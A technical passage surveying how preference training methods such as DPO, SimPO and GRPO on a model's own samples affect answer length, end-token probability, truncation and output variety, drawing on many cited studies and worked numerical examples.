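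In the second row, the rise in the ending probability creates a gap between the two responses on both scores, but the averaged gap shrinks quickly as responses get longer. For responses of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, the summed gap would be the same as in the table, while the averaged gap would be about a hundredth of its size.

The summed score can also make training favour long answers. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the DPO loss of 1,000 random samples and finds that the loss is larger when the preferred response is the longer of the two. A uniform decline like the one in the table would produce this pattern. Since DPO gives the most weight to the pairs with the largest loss, the model then learns mainly from pairs that favour the longer response.

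### REFA and the case against averaging alone

Without a reference model, a score summed over tokens strongly favours short responses, so SimPO and similar losses use the average instead. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argued that averaging creates a different shortcut.

Later tokens in a response tend to be easier to predict, so the average log-probability per token rises with length. Gupta and colleagues found this trend in UltraFeedback's responses with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They argue that a loss that favors a low average for bad responses could therefore be reduced by making those responses shorter. For example, if a bad response averages −0.5 per token at full length and −0.8 when cut short, shortening it adds 0.3 to the per-token margin without teaching the model why the response was bad.

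This argument has a gap. The proof treats length as something training adjusts directly, but the loss scores a rejected response whose length is fixed. Training instead adjusts token probabilities, and it pushes down the probability of the rejected response's own end token. The shortcut therefore needs an extra step, such as probability shifting to the end token mid-response, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure one.

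Their remedy is to add a penalty on the end token:

$$\lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; L - |y|),$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. For a 100-token response whose longest rival has 400 tokens, an ending probability of 0.8 and $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ give a penalty of 0.012. The sum covers preferred responses too, so a good answer that is properly brief also becomes less likely to stop where it should.

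On fixed UltraFeedback responses, a larger $\lambda$ made Mistral-7B's answers longer, and win rates peaked at a moderate $\lambda$ of around $5 \times 10^{-5}$. This shows that the penalty controls length, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier answers had been cut short, because Gupta and colleagues did not count incomplete answers. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own samples, five per prompt, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.7%, compared with a published 44.7% for SimPO. Their loss also compares groups of two good and two bad responses, so the end-token penalty may account for little of that improvement.

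Reversing the sign of such a term has the opposite effect. Answers became shorter with a reward for the end token's log-probability where each training response stops.

### A solution that stopped too soon

In *SELF-EXPLORE*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a DPO model that stopped before finishing its solution. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. In their example, a man wants to replace 600 films: 200 belong to series and cost $6 each, 160 are older and cost $5 each, and the other 240 cost $10 each. The DPO model worked out the three groups, calculated $2,400 for the last one and gave that as the total instead of $4,400.

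This is a single example, and Hwang and colleagues give no rate for such errors. The answer also ends with a complete concluding sentence and an end token, so a search for answers cut off mid-sentence would miss it.

The training data may have contributed. In an early run, the rejected solutions included their conclusions, and the trained model often gave final answers that contradicted its reasoning. The researchers then removed the conclusion and the end token from every rejected solution but kept both in the preferred solutions. The loss could therefore favor concluding but never penalize a wrong conclusion. In the simple model above, the end tokens no longer cancel, so quadrupling the ending probability adds 1.39 to the gap regardless of the two lengths.

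Their main remedy works on single steps. The model samples four continuations from each step of a wrong solution. The rejected response is the first step from which none of the four reaches the right answer, and the preferred response is a complete correct continuation from just before that step. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 74.8% with ordinary pairs to 78.5%, and on MATH it rose from 34.9% to 37.7%. When the preferred response contained only the next correct step, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.7%. The model trained on single steps also finished the film problem correctly.

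Other developers mask the end token in both the preferred and the rejected response. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes doing this because the loss would otherwise push the probability of the same token both up and down. Masking restores the symmetry between the two responses, but the probability of ending can still drift as the probabilities of other tokens change. An SFT term that includes the end token would keep it stable.

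### Growing length in iterative DPO

With several rounds of DPO, the more common problem is that answers keep getting longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat-3.5 for three rounds. The first round used Nectar, a dataset of other models' answers. In the second and third, the current model wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model chose the better one.

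By the third round of ordinary DPO, answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Many contained meaningless repetition. The model beat GPT-4 in 57.6% of comparisons, but correcting for length lowered this to 45.5%.

Liu and colleagues then added the difference in length to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

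With their value of $\alpha = 0.02$, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a bonus of 2, as if the model had already partly learned the pair. This lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one. They left the length term out of the first round because the starting model's answers were shorter than those of the leading models.

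| | Average length | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no length term | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, with length term | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with length term | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, ordinary DPO | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

The length term stopped responses from getting longer, and the corrected win rate still improved, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 65.8% over the three rounds, with most of the drop in round 2. The experiment does not show what caused the growth, since either a reward model that favors long answers or a summed loss would lengthen them.

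A length term can do harm when the better answer has to be long. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, warns that the term may suppress the loss on those responses and so make the model worse at complex problems.

### What happens to the end token under SFT, DPO and SimPO

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the end token's probability after SFT, DPO and SimPO on pairs made entirely of a model's own samples. The closest study is *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to play the therapist in dialogues with autistic children without agreeing to a child's mistakes. A model fine-tuned on therapy dialogues wrote one answer in each of the 912 pairs, and GPT-4.1 made the other by editing the first as little as possible.

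The researchers fed each model a complete reference answer and read off the probability that it would stop there. After DPO this probability was much lower than after SFT. The models' own answers changed accordingly, here with Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Average tokens | Answers of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
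| SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The paper's own DPO variant, TD-DPO, doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected answer that differ from the preferred answer and halves the weight of tokens the two answers share. The probability of stopping for a model trained this way stayed close to that of the SFT model.

The preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones (16.3 characters against 12.8), so the simple model correctly predicts that DPO would delay the ending. It also predicts a delay under SimPO, but SimPO's answers became shorter. This shortening fits Gupta and colleagues' concern about averaging. There is little sign that the shorter answers were incomplete, though, because on ordinary therapy dialogues they resembled the reference answers about as closely as SFT's did.

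Preference training on a model's own samples can lengthen its outputs even when the preferred responses are almost always shorter. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 into a model that reads and writes single bytes, then tried to stop it repeating itself. They drew 61,600 samples, of which 11.9% were repetitive or hit the output limit, and paired clean samples with these bad ones. The preferred response was shorter in 99% of pairs, with a median of 634 bytes against 4,918. After DPO with averaged log-ratios, the share of bad samples fell to 7.7%, but the mean output length tripled, from 1,198 to 3,681 bytes, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%.

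Fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7%. A third attempt cut bad samples to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. Of the 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues blame the rule of preferring the shortest sample, which favoured answers with no reasoning. They changed the rule so that the preferred answer's reasoning must be at least a quarter as long as the rejected answer's, and the two answers' total lengths must be as close as possible.

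Preferences over single tokens avoid the length problem, because both options are one token long. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage that uses such preferences for reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so the training rejects the token where the loop begins and prefers alternatives that the model ranked as plausible. An extra loss term keeps the other logits near their starting values.

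### Length collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a different method, can push length to either extreme. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained models of at most a billion parameters with GRPO. This method samples a group of answers to each question from the model and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so the model trains only on its own text. They sampled 16 answers to each GSM8K problem and limited each answer to 200 tokens.

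When Qwen2.5-0.5B was rewarded for giving a correct answer, including a whole number and using the right format, its answers shrank to little more than digits, and in some collapsed runs they were only about 10 tokens long. The reward for whole numbers rose sharply, while correctness got worse. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the same model produced answers that reached the length limit early in training, and none of its rewards improved.

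The reward explains the short answers, since giving only a number is the easiest way to earn part of it. A preference loss has no such reward, but a scorer that picks the pairs can introduce the same incentive. The near-empty samples in the ranking runs and the shrinking sentences in repeated DPO arose without any reward for brevity.

### Separating concise answers from truncated ones

A drop in average length is harmless if the shorter answers contain everything the question needs. For problems with checkable answers, the developer should compare accuracy separately on those that had long solutions before training, because truncation does the most damage there. The check has to cover content as well as form, as the film problem shows.

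Developers can also check whether a short answer ended too early by removing its end token and letting the frozen starting model continue it. If the continuation adds only pleasantries or a summary, the answer was probably complete. If it adds a step that changes the result, training has probably made the model stop too early.

The ending probability takes little compute to measure on complete answers outside the training set. The developer should record it at the true end and at random points in the middle, before and after training. A rise in the middle suggests truncation, and a fall at the end suggests answers that will run on. A rise only at the true end means the model now predicts the end of an answer more confidently. Lai and colleagues measured it only at the true end, which is enough to detect overlong answers but not truncated ones.

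Faulty training data can produce the same symptoms as a faulty loss. A sample that hit the output limit has no end token. If the training code adds one anyway, SFT teaches the model to stop mid-sentence. Zhang and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which is training on text that was cut off by software that interrupts repetition. They switched that software off while they drew samples.

The opposite error is to leave the real end token out of the loss. Many training programs pad short examples to a common length with the end token and exclude padding from the loss. If the program identifies padding by the token alone, it excludes the real ending too, and the model gets no direct training in when to stop. Printing the last few tokens of some training examples, and whether each counts towards the loss, exposes both errors.

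The sampling software must also stop at the token the model uses to end a response. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examines this in on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's samples. The Qwen3 base model ends responses with one token, while the post-trained version also uses another that marks the end of a chat turn. Letting the sampler stop at either token did not fix the mismatch, because the teacher still gave the student's end token the wrong training signal.

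## Choosing which samples to pair, and what it does to variety

A developer who trains a model by preference on its own samples has to choose which samples to pair. This choice affects the variety of the model's outputs because training amplifies whatever distinguishes the preferred samples from the rejected ones, including differences unrelated to quality.

### The distribution that reward training aims for

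As the derivation of DPO showed, maximising a reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model leads to probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often, and a reward model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's exponential factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times B's, so the ideal model gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. With $\beta = 0.02$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or more than 20,000 to 1, so users would almost never see B even though it is almost as good as A.

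When two answers earn the same reward, the ideal model keeps their relative frequency from the reference model, so a good answer that was rarer than an equally good one stays rarer. For example, if A and B both score 1.0 but the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, the ideal model does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes narrowing. Developers commonly use a weak Kullback–Leibler penalty and give every correct answer the same reward, and both choices tend to produce a target distribution with a single peak. A better optimiser would not help, because even a model that matched this target exactly would have little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the "forward" version of the penalty does not reliably give more variety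 than the "reverse" version, because changing the penalty also changes the target. Many researchers had blamed the penalty's direction for narrowing, since fitting a model with the forward version usually spreads probability more widely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the ideal model gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce, and infers that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be tiny. At $\beta = 0.02$, answer B would turn up about once in 22,000 samples.

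One remedy is to change the reward. The formula shows how large a bonus a neglected answer $y$ needs to become as likely as an equally good, common answer $z$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In the nine-to-one example at $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is 0.22. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* applies this correction only to good answers, and reports more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Without a penalty, the model should produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, which gives A 56% and B 44%. Both remedies are for reinforcement learning, where the developer sets the reward directly, whereas in DPO the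 developer sets it only by choosing the pairs.

### How the pairs set DPO's target

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss for a given set of pairs. Let $p_w(y)$ be the share of preferred responses that are $y$, and $p_l(y)$ its share among the rejected ones. If the developer draws the two sides independently, the solution is

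$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The exponent makes this target extremely sensitive to small differences between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the task is to invent a person's name, and "Astrid" makes up 11% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target multiplies Astrid's probability, relative to that of a name equally common on both sides, by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. In 1,000 pairs, that is 110 Astrids against 100, a difference that easily arises by chance.

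*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives a formula for the rejected responses that would produce a desired model, assuming that the preferred responses come from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, making an answer ten times rarer requires it to be only about 26% more common among the rejected responses than among the preferred ones. Most training runs stop long before they reach such a target, but the formula still shows the direction in which each pairing rule pushes the model.

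### Preferring rare answers to common ones

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin and colleagues choose pairs that favour variety. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generates all the training text. It writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. Answers in the top $\rho$ percent of the score range count as good, and those in the bottom $\rho$ percent count as poor. The preferred response is the rarest good answer, and the rejected response is the most common poor one. At $\rho = 0$, the rule pairs the best answer with the worst. The loss is ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

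The main test used a single prompt asking for a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a strict format. Valid answers had a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. Since all valid answers had the same reward, the researchers used a new pairing that matched rare valid answers with common ones, based on how often a name, city or occupation occurred. They added some pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect the format. For comparison, they ran SFT on valid samples, and DPO that preferred valid samples to invalid ones. Each trained model produced 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

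| Training | Valid answers | Different first names | Different cities | Average distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 1,390 | 630 | 24.1% |
| SFT | 99.6% | 2,210 | 910 | 17.4% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 2,280 | 1,040 | 20.4% |
| Rare over common | 98.7% | 4,900 | 2,750 | 45.0% |
| Online SFT | 99.5% | 2,480 | 690 | 17.1% |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 1,160 | 320 | 8.5% |
| Online, rare over common | 99.8% | 5,190 | 4,530 | 54.1% |

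The new pairing more than doubled the number of different names that offline DPO produced, and a separate reward model rated the valid answers about equally in all seven rows. The test favours the method, however, because it counts the same attributes that the pairing rule selects for. Rarity can also be measured by an answer's probability under the model, but an improbable answer may be odd rather than original. When the researchers used this measure, the online version's reward-model score fell from 0.141 to 0.134 and its valid share fell to 98.3%.

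Online DPO lost more variety than offline DPO even though its rewards were steadier during training, so a steady reward curve doesn't show that variety is intact. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that offline training saturated quickly because the task had only one prompt. They attribute online training's tendency to lose variety to a feedback loop in which less varied samples become less varied training data.

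All valid answers had the same reward, so the reward-tilted target would have kept their proportions and does not explain why online DPO lost variety. A more likely explanation is that the pairs never compared one valid answer with another. Nothing in the data kept the proportions of names from changing, and each update started from a slightly narrower set of samples.

The formula also suggests a risk in the new pairing. A name that makes up 2% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones would nearly vanish at the exact optimum. Offline training fixes these shares in advance, so it could replace one imbalance with another if it ran long enough. The researchers stopped early, choosing a checkpoint by its share of valid answers. Online training recomputes rarity during training, so a name is no longer targeted for rejection once it becomes rare, which may be why the online version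 did better.

In another task, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The researchers trained offline on 5,000 titles with 100 samples each, and for DPO they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. With $\rho = 30\%$, the new pairing produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but the reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen answers from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared eleven times. Sixteen answers from the new model contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

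The choice of $\rho$ trades quality for variety. The researchers gave each model's keywords to the untrained Llama, which wrote a paragraph-long story from them:

| Keywords from | Different words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| New pairing, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| New pairing, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| New pairing, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At 30%, the stories used a wider vocabulary than the starting model's at almost the same reward. At 50%, every sample counted as either good or poor, and quality clearly fell. These results are word counts, so we can't tell from them whether the plots varied as much as the vocabulary.

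### Own samples against another model's

Everything in the persona experiment came from the model being trained. Testing whether that matters requires repeating the same procedure with another model's text. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) did this with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model.

They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. EuroLLM answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the answers. SFT used the highest-scoring answer. DPO paired it with one that scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. They then trained EuroLLM in the same way on answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. The table shows the change in test score, averaged over the seven languages, for models trained on all seven together. The tests cover reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar.

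| EuroLLM-9B trained on | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Its own samples | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| aya-3B's samples | −6.8 | +0.2 |
| An existing dataset, mostly machine-translated | −6.3 | – |

The origin of the text made a large difference to SFT and very little to DPO, which fits how the two losses work. SFT moves the model towards whatever text it is trained on, and EuroLLM's own samples already resemble what it writes. DPO uses only the differences between the two answers in a pair, so if both answers share a style unlike the model's own, its effect partly cancels out.

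Zhang, Basirat and Elliott go further and conclude that DPO's gains require samples from the model being trained. The difference of only 0.2 points between the averages is weak support for this. The source of the samples also wasn't the only thing that changed. aya-3B is a smaller model, and the researchers sampled it at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, so its text was probably both weaker and less varied.

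The table also doesn't show that SFT inherently damages a model more than DPO does, because SFT ran at a learning rate 40 times as high. SFT sometimes did damage even when a model trained on its own samples. When the researchers used SFT to train aya-3B on its own best answers, its scores fell by 3.0 to 10.6 points, depending on the language. DPO on aya-3B's own pairs changed them by no more than 0.6 points.

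On open-ended prompts, an automatic judge preferred EuroLLM after DPO to the same model before DPO in 54% to 58% of comparisons, and aya-3B in 56% to 66%. A different judge found smaller gains, and preferred the original aya-3B in Danish and English. The study did not measure variety, so it cannot show whether the outputs also became less varied.

It also included a small comparison of offline and online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline training raised scores by about 0.6 points and held the gain, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. In the persona experiment, online training was the more stable of the two. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott treat the Danish result as suggestive, and that run drew only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. They suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases because the model being trained kept adapting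 to the reward model's scores.

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, makes a stronger claim about outside text. It argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a preferred response that the reference model would hardly ever write, because the response's score would be enormous and the gradient would vanish. But a DPO score measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. It starts at zero for every response, however improbable, so such a pair starts with the same weight as any other.

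Mixing some of the model's own answers with those of other models may be enough to get much of the benefit. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family on other models' answers, then added pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own. With 10% of such pairs, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and with 20% it was 39.2%. When the preferred responses were poor, the same additions raised the win rate only from 25.8% to about 27.5%.

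When all the preferred responses come from an outside source and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO behaves much like SFT. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, its gradient is approximately that of SFT on the preferred responses plus a penalty for drift. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for continued SFT. Chen and colleagues' self-play method uses a similar pairing. With this pairing, the model should take on the variety of the preferred text, so a narrow source will probably produce a narrow model even though the rejected responses are the model's own.

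### How much of the loss belongs to DPO

A model usually goes through SFT before DPO, so a finished model's lack of variety may have little to do with preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much diversity was lost at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks.

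| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

None of the SFT or DPO text came from the models being trained. For the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its SFT and trained on another 2.2 million examples, many from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. The preference pairs relied mainly on the contrast between a stronger and a weaker Qwen model.

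SFT on a narrow source therefore caused most of the loss of variety in the Think line. DPO removed little there partly because little variety remained. It removed about a tenth of what the Think model still had, and more than a third of what the Instruct model had. The two lines also used different preference pairs, so the study doesn't show how much DPO would remove from a model that SFT had not already narrowed. On three mathematics and programming tasks, variety rose slightly during DPO in the Think line.

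Only the reinforcement learning stage used the models' own samples. In the RL-Zero line it was the only stage, with no SFT or DPO before it. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety, although the reward-tilted target for training without a penalty contains only the highest-scoring answers. They must have stopped far from that target, which gives the direction of training but is little help in predicting how far a particular run will go. They were also much less reliable, with 50% to 61% of answers correct on GSM8K, compared with 93% for the Think model and 80% for the Instruct model.

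*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also tested whether the Think models' outputs became less varied because the models reason before answering. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore the variety.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. To separate this loss from the rest, the Olmo 3 study compares the drop in embedding distance among all answers with the drop among correct answers.

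| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three tests | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Post-training mostly removed broken programs on HumanEval but mostly removed acceptable alternatives on IFEval. A single figure such as "62% of variety lost" doesn't show which kind of output was lost.

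On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers per problem right, and these amounted to 1.7 effective answers. The trained models got about 15 right, but these amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had less to gain because it was already right most of the time. But on algebra problems, two models that were both about 49% accurate gained 15 and 7 points from voting, and the one that gained more had twice the variety among its correct answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

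Open-ended tasks have no correct answers to separate out. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and the Instruct line. An automatic judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at win rates would see a clear improvement and miss the loss of variety.

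### Best against worst

The usual way to build preference pairs from a model's own samples is to pair the answers to each prompt that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Like SFT on only the top-ranked samples, this method turns a reward model's slight but consistent bias toward one style into strong training pressure against other styles that people like just as much.

The rule also has problems with quality. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, applied it to four versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using each model's own samples. Scores fluctuated or fell as the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, even though more samples should give better pairs.

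To find out why, they drew 200 samples per prompt and marked seven positions in each prompt's scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They trained a separate model for each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual rule. Pairing the maximum against the minimum gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose losses they compared, but again the lower loss did not produce a better model.

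One practical rule is to choose the preferred answer from all the samples and the rejected answer from only five of them. With 400 samples per prompt, this reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best sample with the worst. Adding samples on the preferred side helped, so the harm from extra samples must come mainly from the rejected side. The worst of several hundred samples may be so unusual that learning to avoid it teaches the model little about its ordinary mistakes.

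Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five samples as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. The rule works anyway, so avoiding the extreme probably matters more than the exact position. Their experiments measured win rates, not variety. The rule still picks the highest-scoring sample as the preferred one, so it offers no protection against the reward model's biases.

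The experiments by Pan and colleagues, which mostly used other models' answers, also suggest that developers can be less strict in choosing the rejected answer. When the best available answer was always preferred, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the next best lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the worst answer was always rejected, lowering the quality of the preferred answer lowered the win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%.

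A developer who wants to keep variety can therefore set a quality threshold and pick the preferred answer at random from everything above it, so that small differences in reward model score don't affect the choice. This does not guarantee stability. In the persona experiment, online DPO with random selection among valid answers still narrowed the model's output. Preferring the rare answers above the threshold counteracts the narrowing and has the best evidence so far.

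### Near-identical pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to use pairs whose answers are almost equally good. One argument for using them is that DPO gives more weight to pairs with a small margin. On this basis, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs that a DPO-trained model scores similarly, as the harder and more instructive examples. But the scores can be close either because the texts are alike or because the model has failed to distinguish two very different answers, and it has the most to learn from the second kind of pair.

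Training on a model's own samples works poorly when the paired answers are close in quality. When Xiao and colleagues paired answers at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with answers at $\mu + \sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 34.6%, compared with 48.2% for the widely separated pair. When they paired the maximum with $\mu + 2\sigma$, the training loss stopped falling, apparently because the model could not distinguish the two. The formula from Pan and colleagues implies the same, since DPO learns almost nothing when the preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same distribution.

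In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for pairing a model's own samples that are close to each other. Their model answers a question with and without a hint written by another model, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer written with the hint. They estimate the distance between the two answers by how much the hint lowers the average log-probability of the answer written without it. They keep the closer half of the pairs, because in distant pairs the hint may have given away the solution. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's average scores on tests of chat, instruction following and mathematics after one round.

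| Pairs kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.95 |
| Closer half | 34.96 |
| Middle 60% | 34.40 |
| More distant half | 34.04 |
| All pairs | 34.65 |

The closer half did best, but it beat no filter by only 0.3 points, and the middle 60% did better in mathematics. Also, because of the hint, even close pairs usually differ in some useful way, which two ordinary samples may not.

Likelihood displacement is the greater concern for stability. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of similar samples from the models themselves made them refuse less often. A developer can avoid such pairs by skipping any prompt whose samples are all about equally good, or by using those samples for SFT.

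### Degenerate outputs as rejected responses

Looping and garbled samples are easy to detect and plainly worse than a normal answer, so it is tempting to use them as rejected responses. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare the same run with and without them. The nearest evidence is the persona task, where training with DPO to prefer valid answers over invalid ones raised the valid share from 45.5% to over 99%. An invalid answer in that task could be readable text in the wrong format, so the result shows only that DPO can remove an obvious fault.

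In theory, such rejected responses have little effect on variety. Suppose 30% of the rejected responses are garbled and the rest are ordinary. The garbled ones lower every ordinary answer's share of the rejected responses by the same factor, which cancels when DPO compares two ordinary answers. But if all the rejected responses are garbled, no pair compares two ordinary answers, so the proportions of ordinary answers can drift, as those of the names did under online DPO.

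Word salad and loops carry different risks as rejected samples. Word salad consists of tokens with low probability under the model, and pushing these down further squeezes probability onto the model's most likely tokens. Squeezing is less of a concern with loops, because most of their tokens are highly predictable after the first repetition. But loops are much longer than normal answers, so the paired samples also differ in length, as with the byte-level model whose outputs grew longer after DPO against repetitive samples.

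Existing filters catch only some broken text. *P²-DPO* keeps a pair only if both responses have a perplexity below a set limit and the gap between their log-probabilities falls within a chosen range. The perplexity limit removes word salad but can let loops through, since a loop is easy to predict. *G-Zero* discards a pair if a standard compression program shrinks the preferred response to less than 15% of its original size. This catches loops, but word salad would pass because it compresses poorly. A developer needs both tests and should always apply them to the preferred response, because DPO would make any broken text there more likely.

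## Repeating the training over several rounds

A single round of preference training usually changes a model only slightly. Over several rounds the changes add up, and so do the effects of any bias in the preference pairs, even a bias too weak to notice after the first round. How fast they build up depends largely on which weights each round starts from, which reference model it uses, and which model writes the rejected responses.

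### What carries over between rounds

A developer can start each round from the last checkpoint or from the initial model. The developer can also keep the same reference model or replace it with the latest checkpoint. Rejected responses can come from the initial model, the latest one or several models.

Refreshing the reference has an effect that is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward $r$ never changes and every round reaches its exact optimum. The second round then applies the same tilt to a model that the first round has already tilted:

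$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the result is the same as after one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the earlier example of two equally common answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the better answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. Two rounds make it 55 times as likely, and five rounds about 22,000 times. A developer would need to raise $\beta$ to 0.5 in each of the five rounds to move the model no further than one round does at 0.1.

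If the reference model stays fixed, every round has the same optimum, so further rounds can bring the model closer to it but not beyond it. The starting weights don't change the optimum, but they affect the result because real training stops long before the optimum, and a run that continues from the last checkpoint keeps the progress from earlier rounds.

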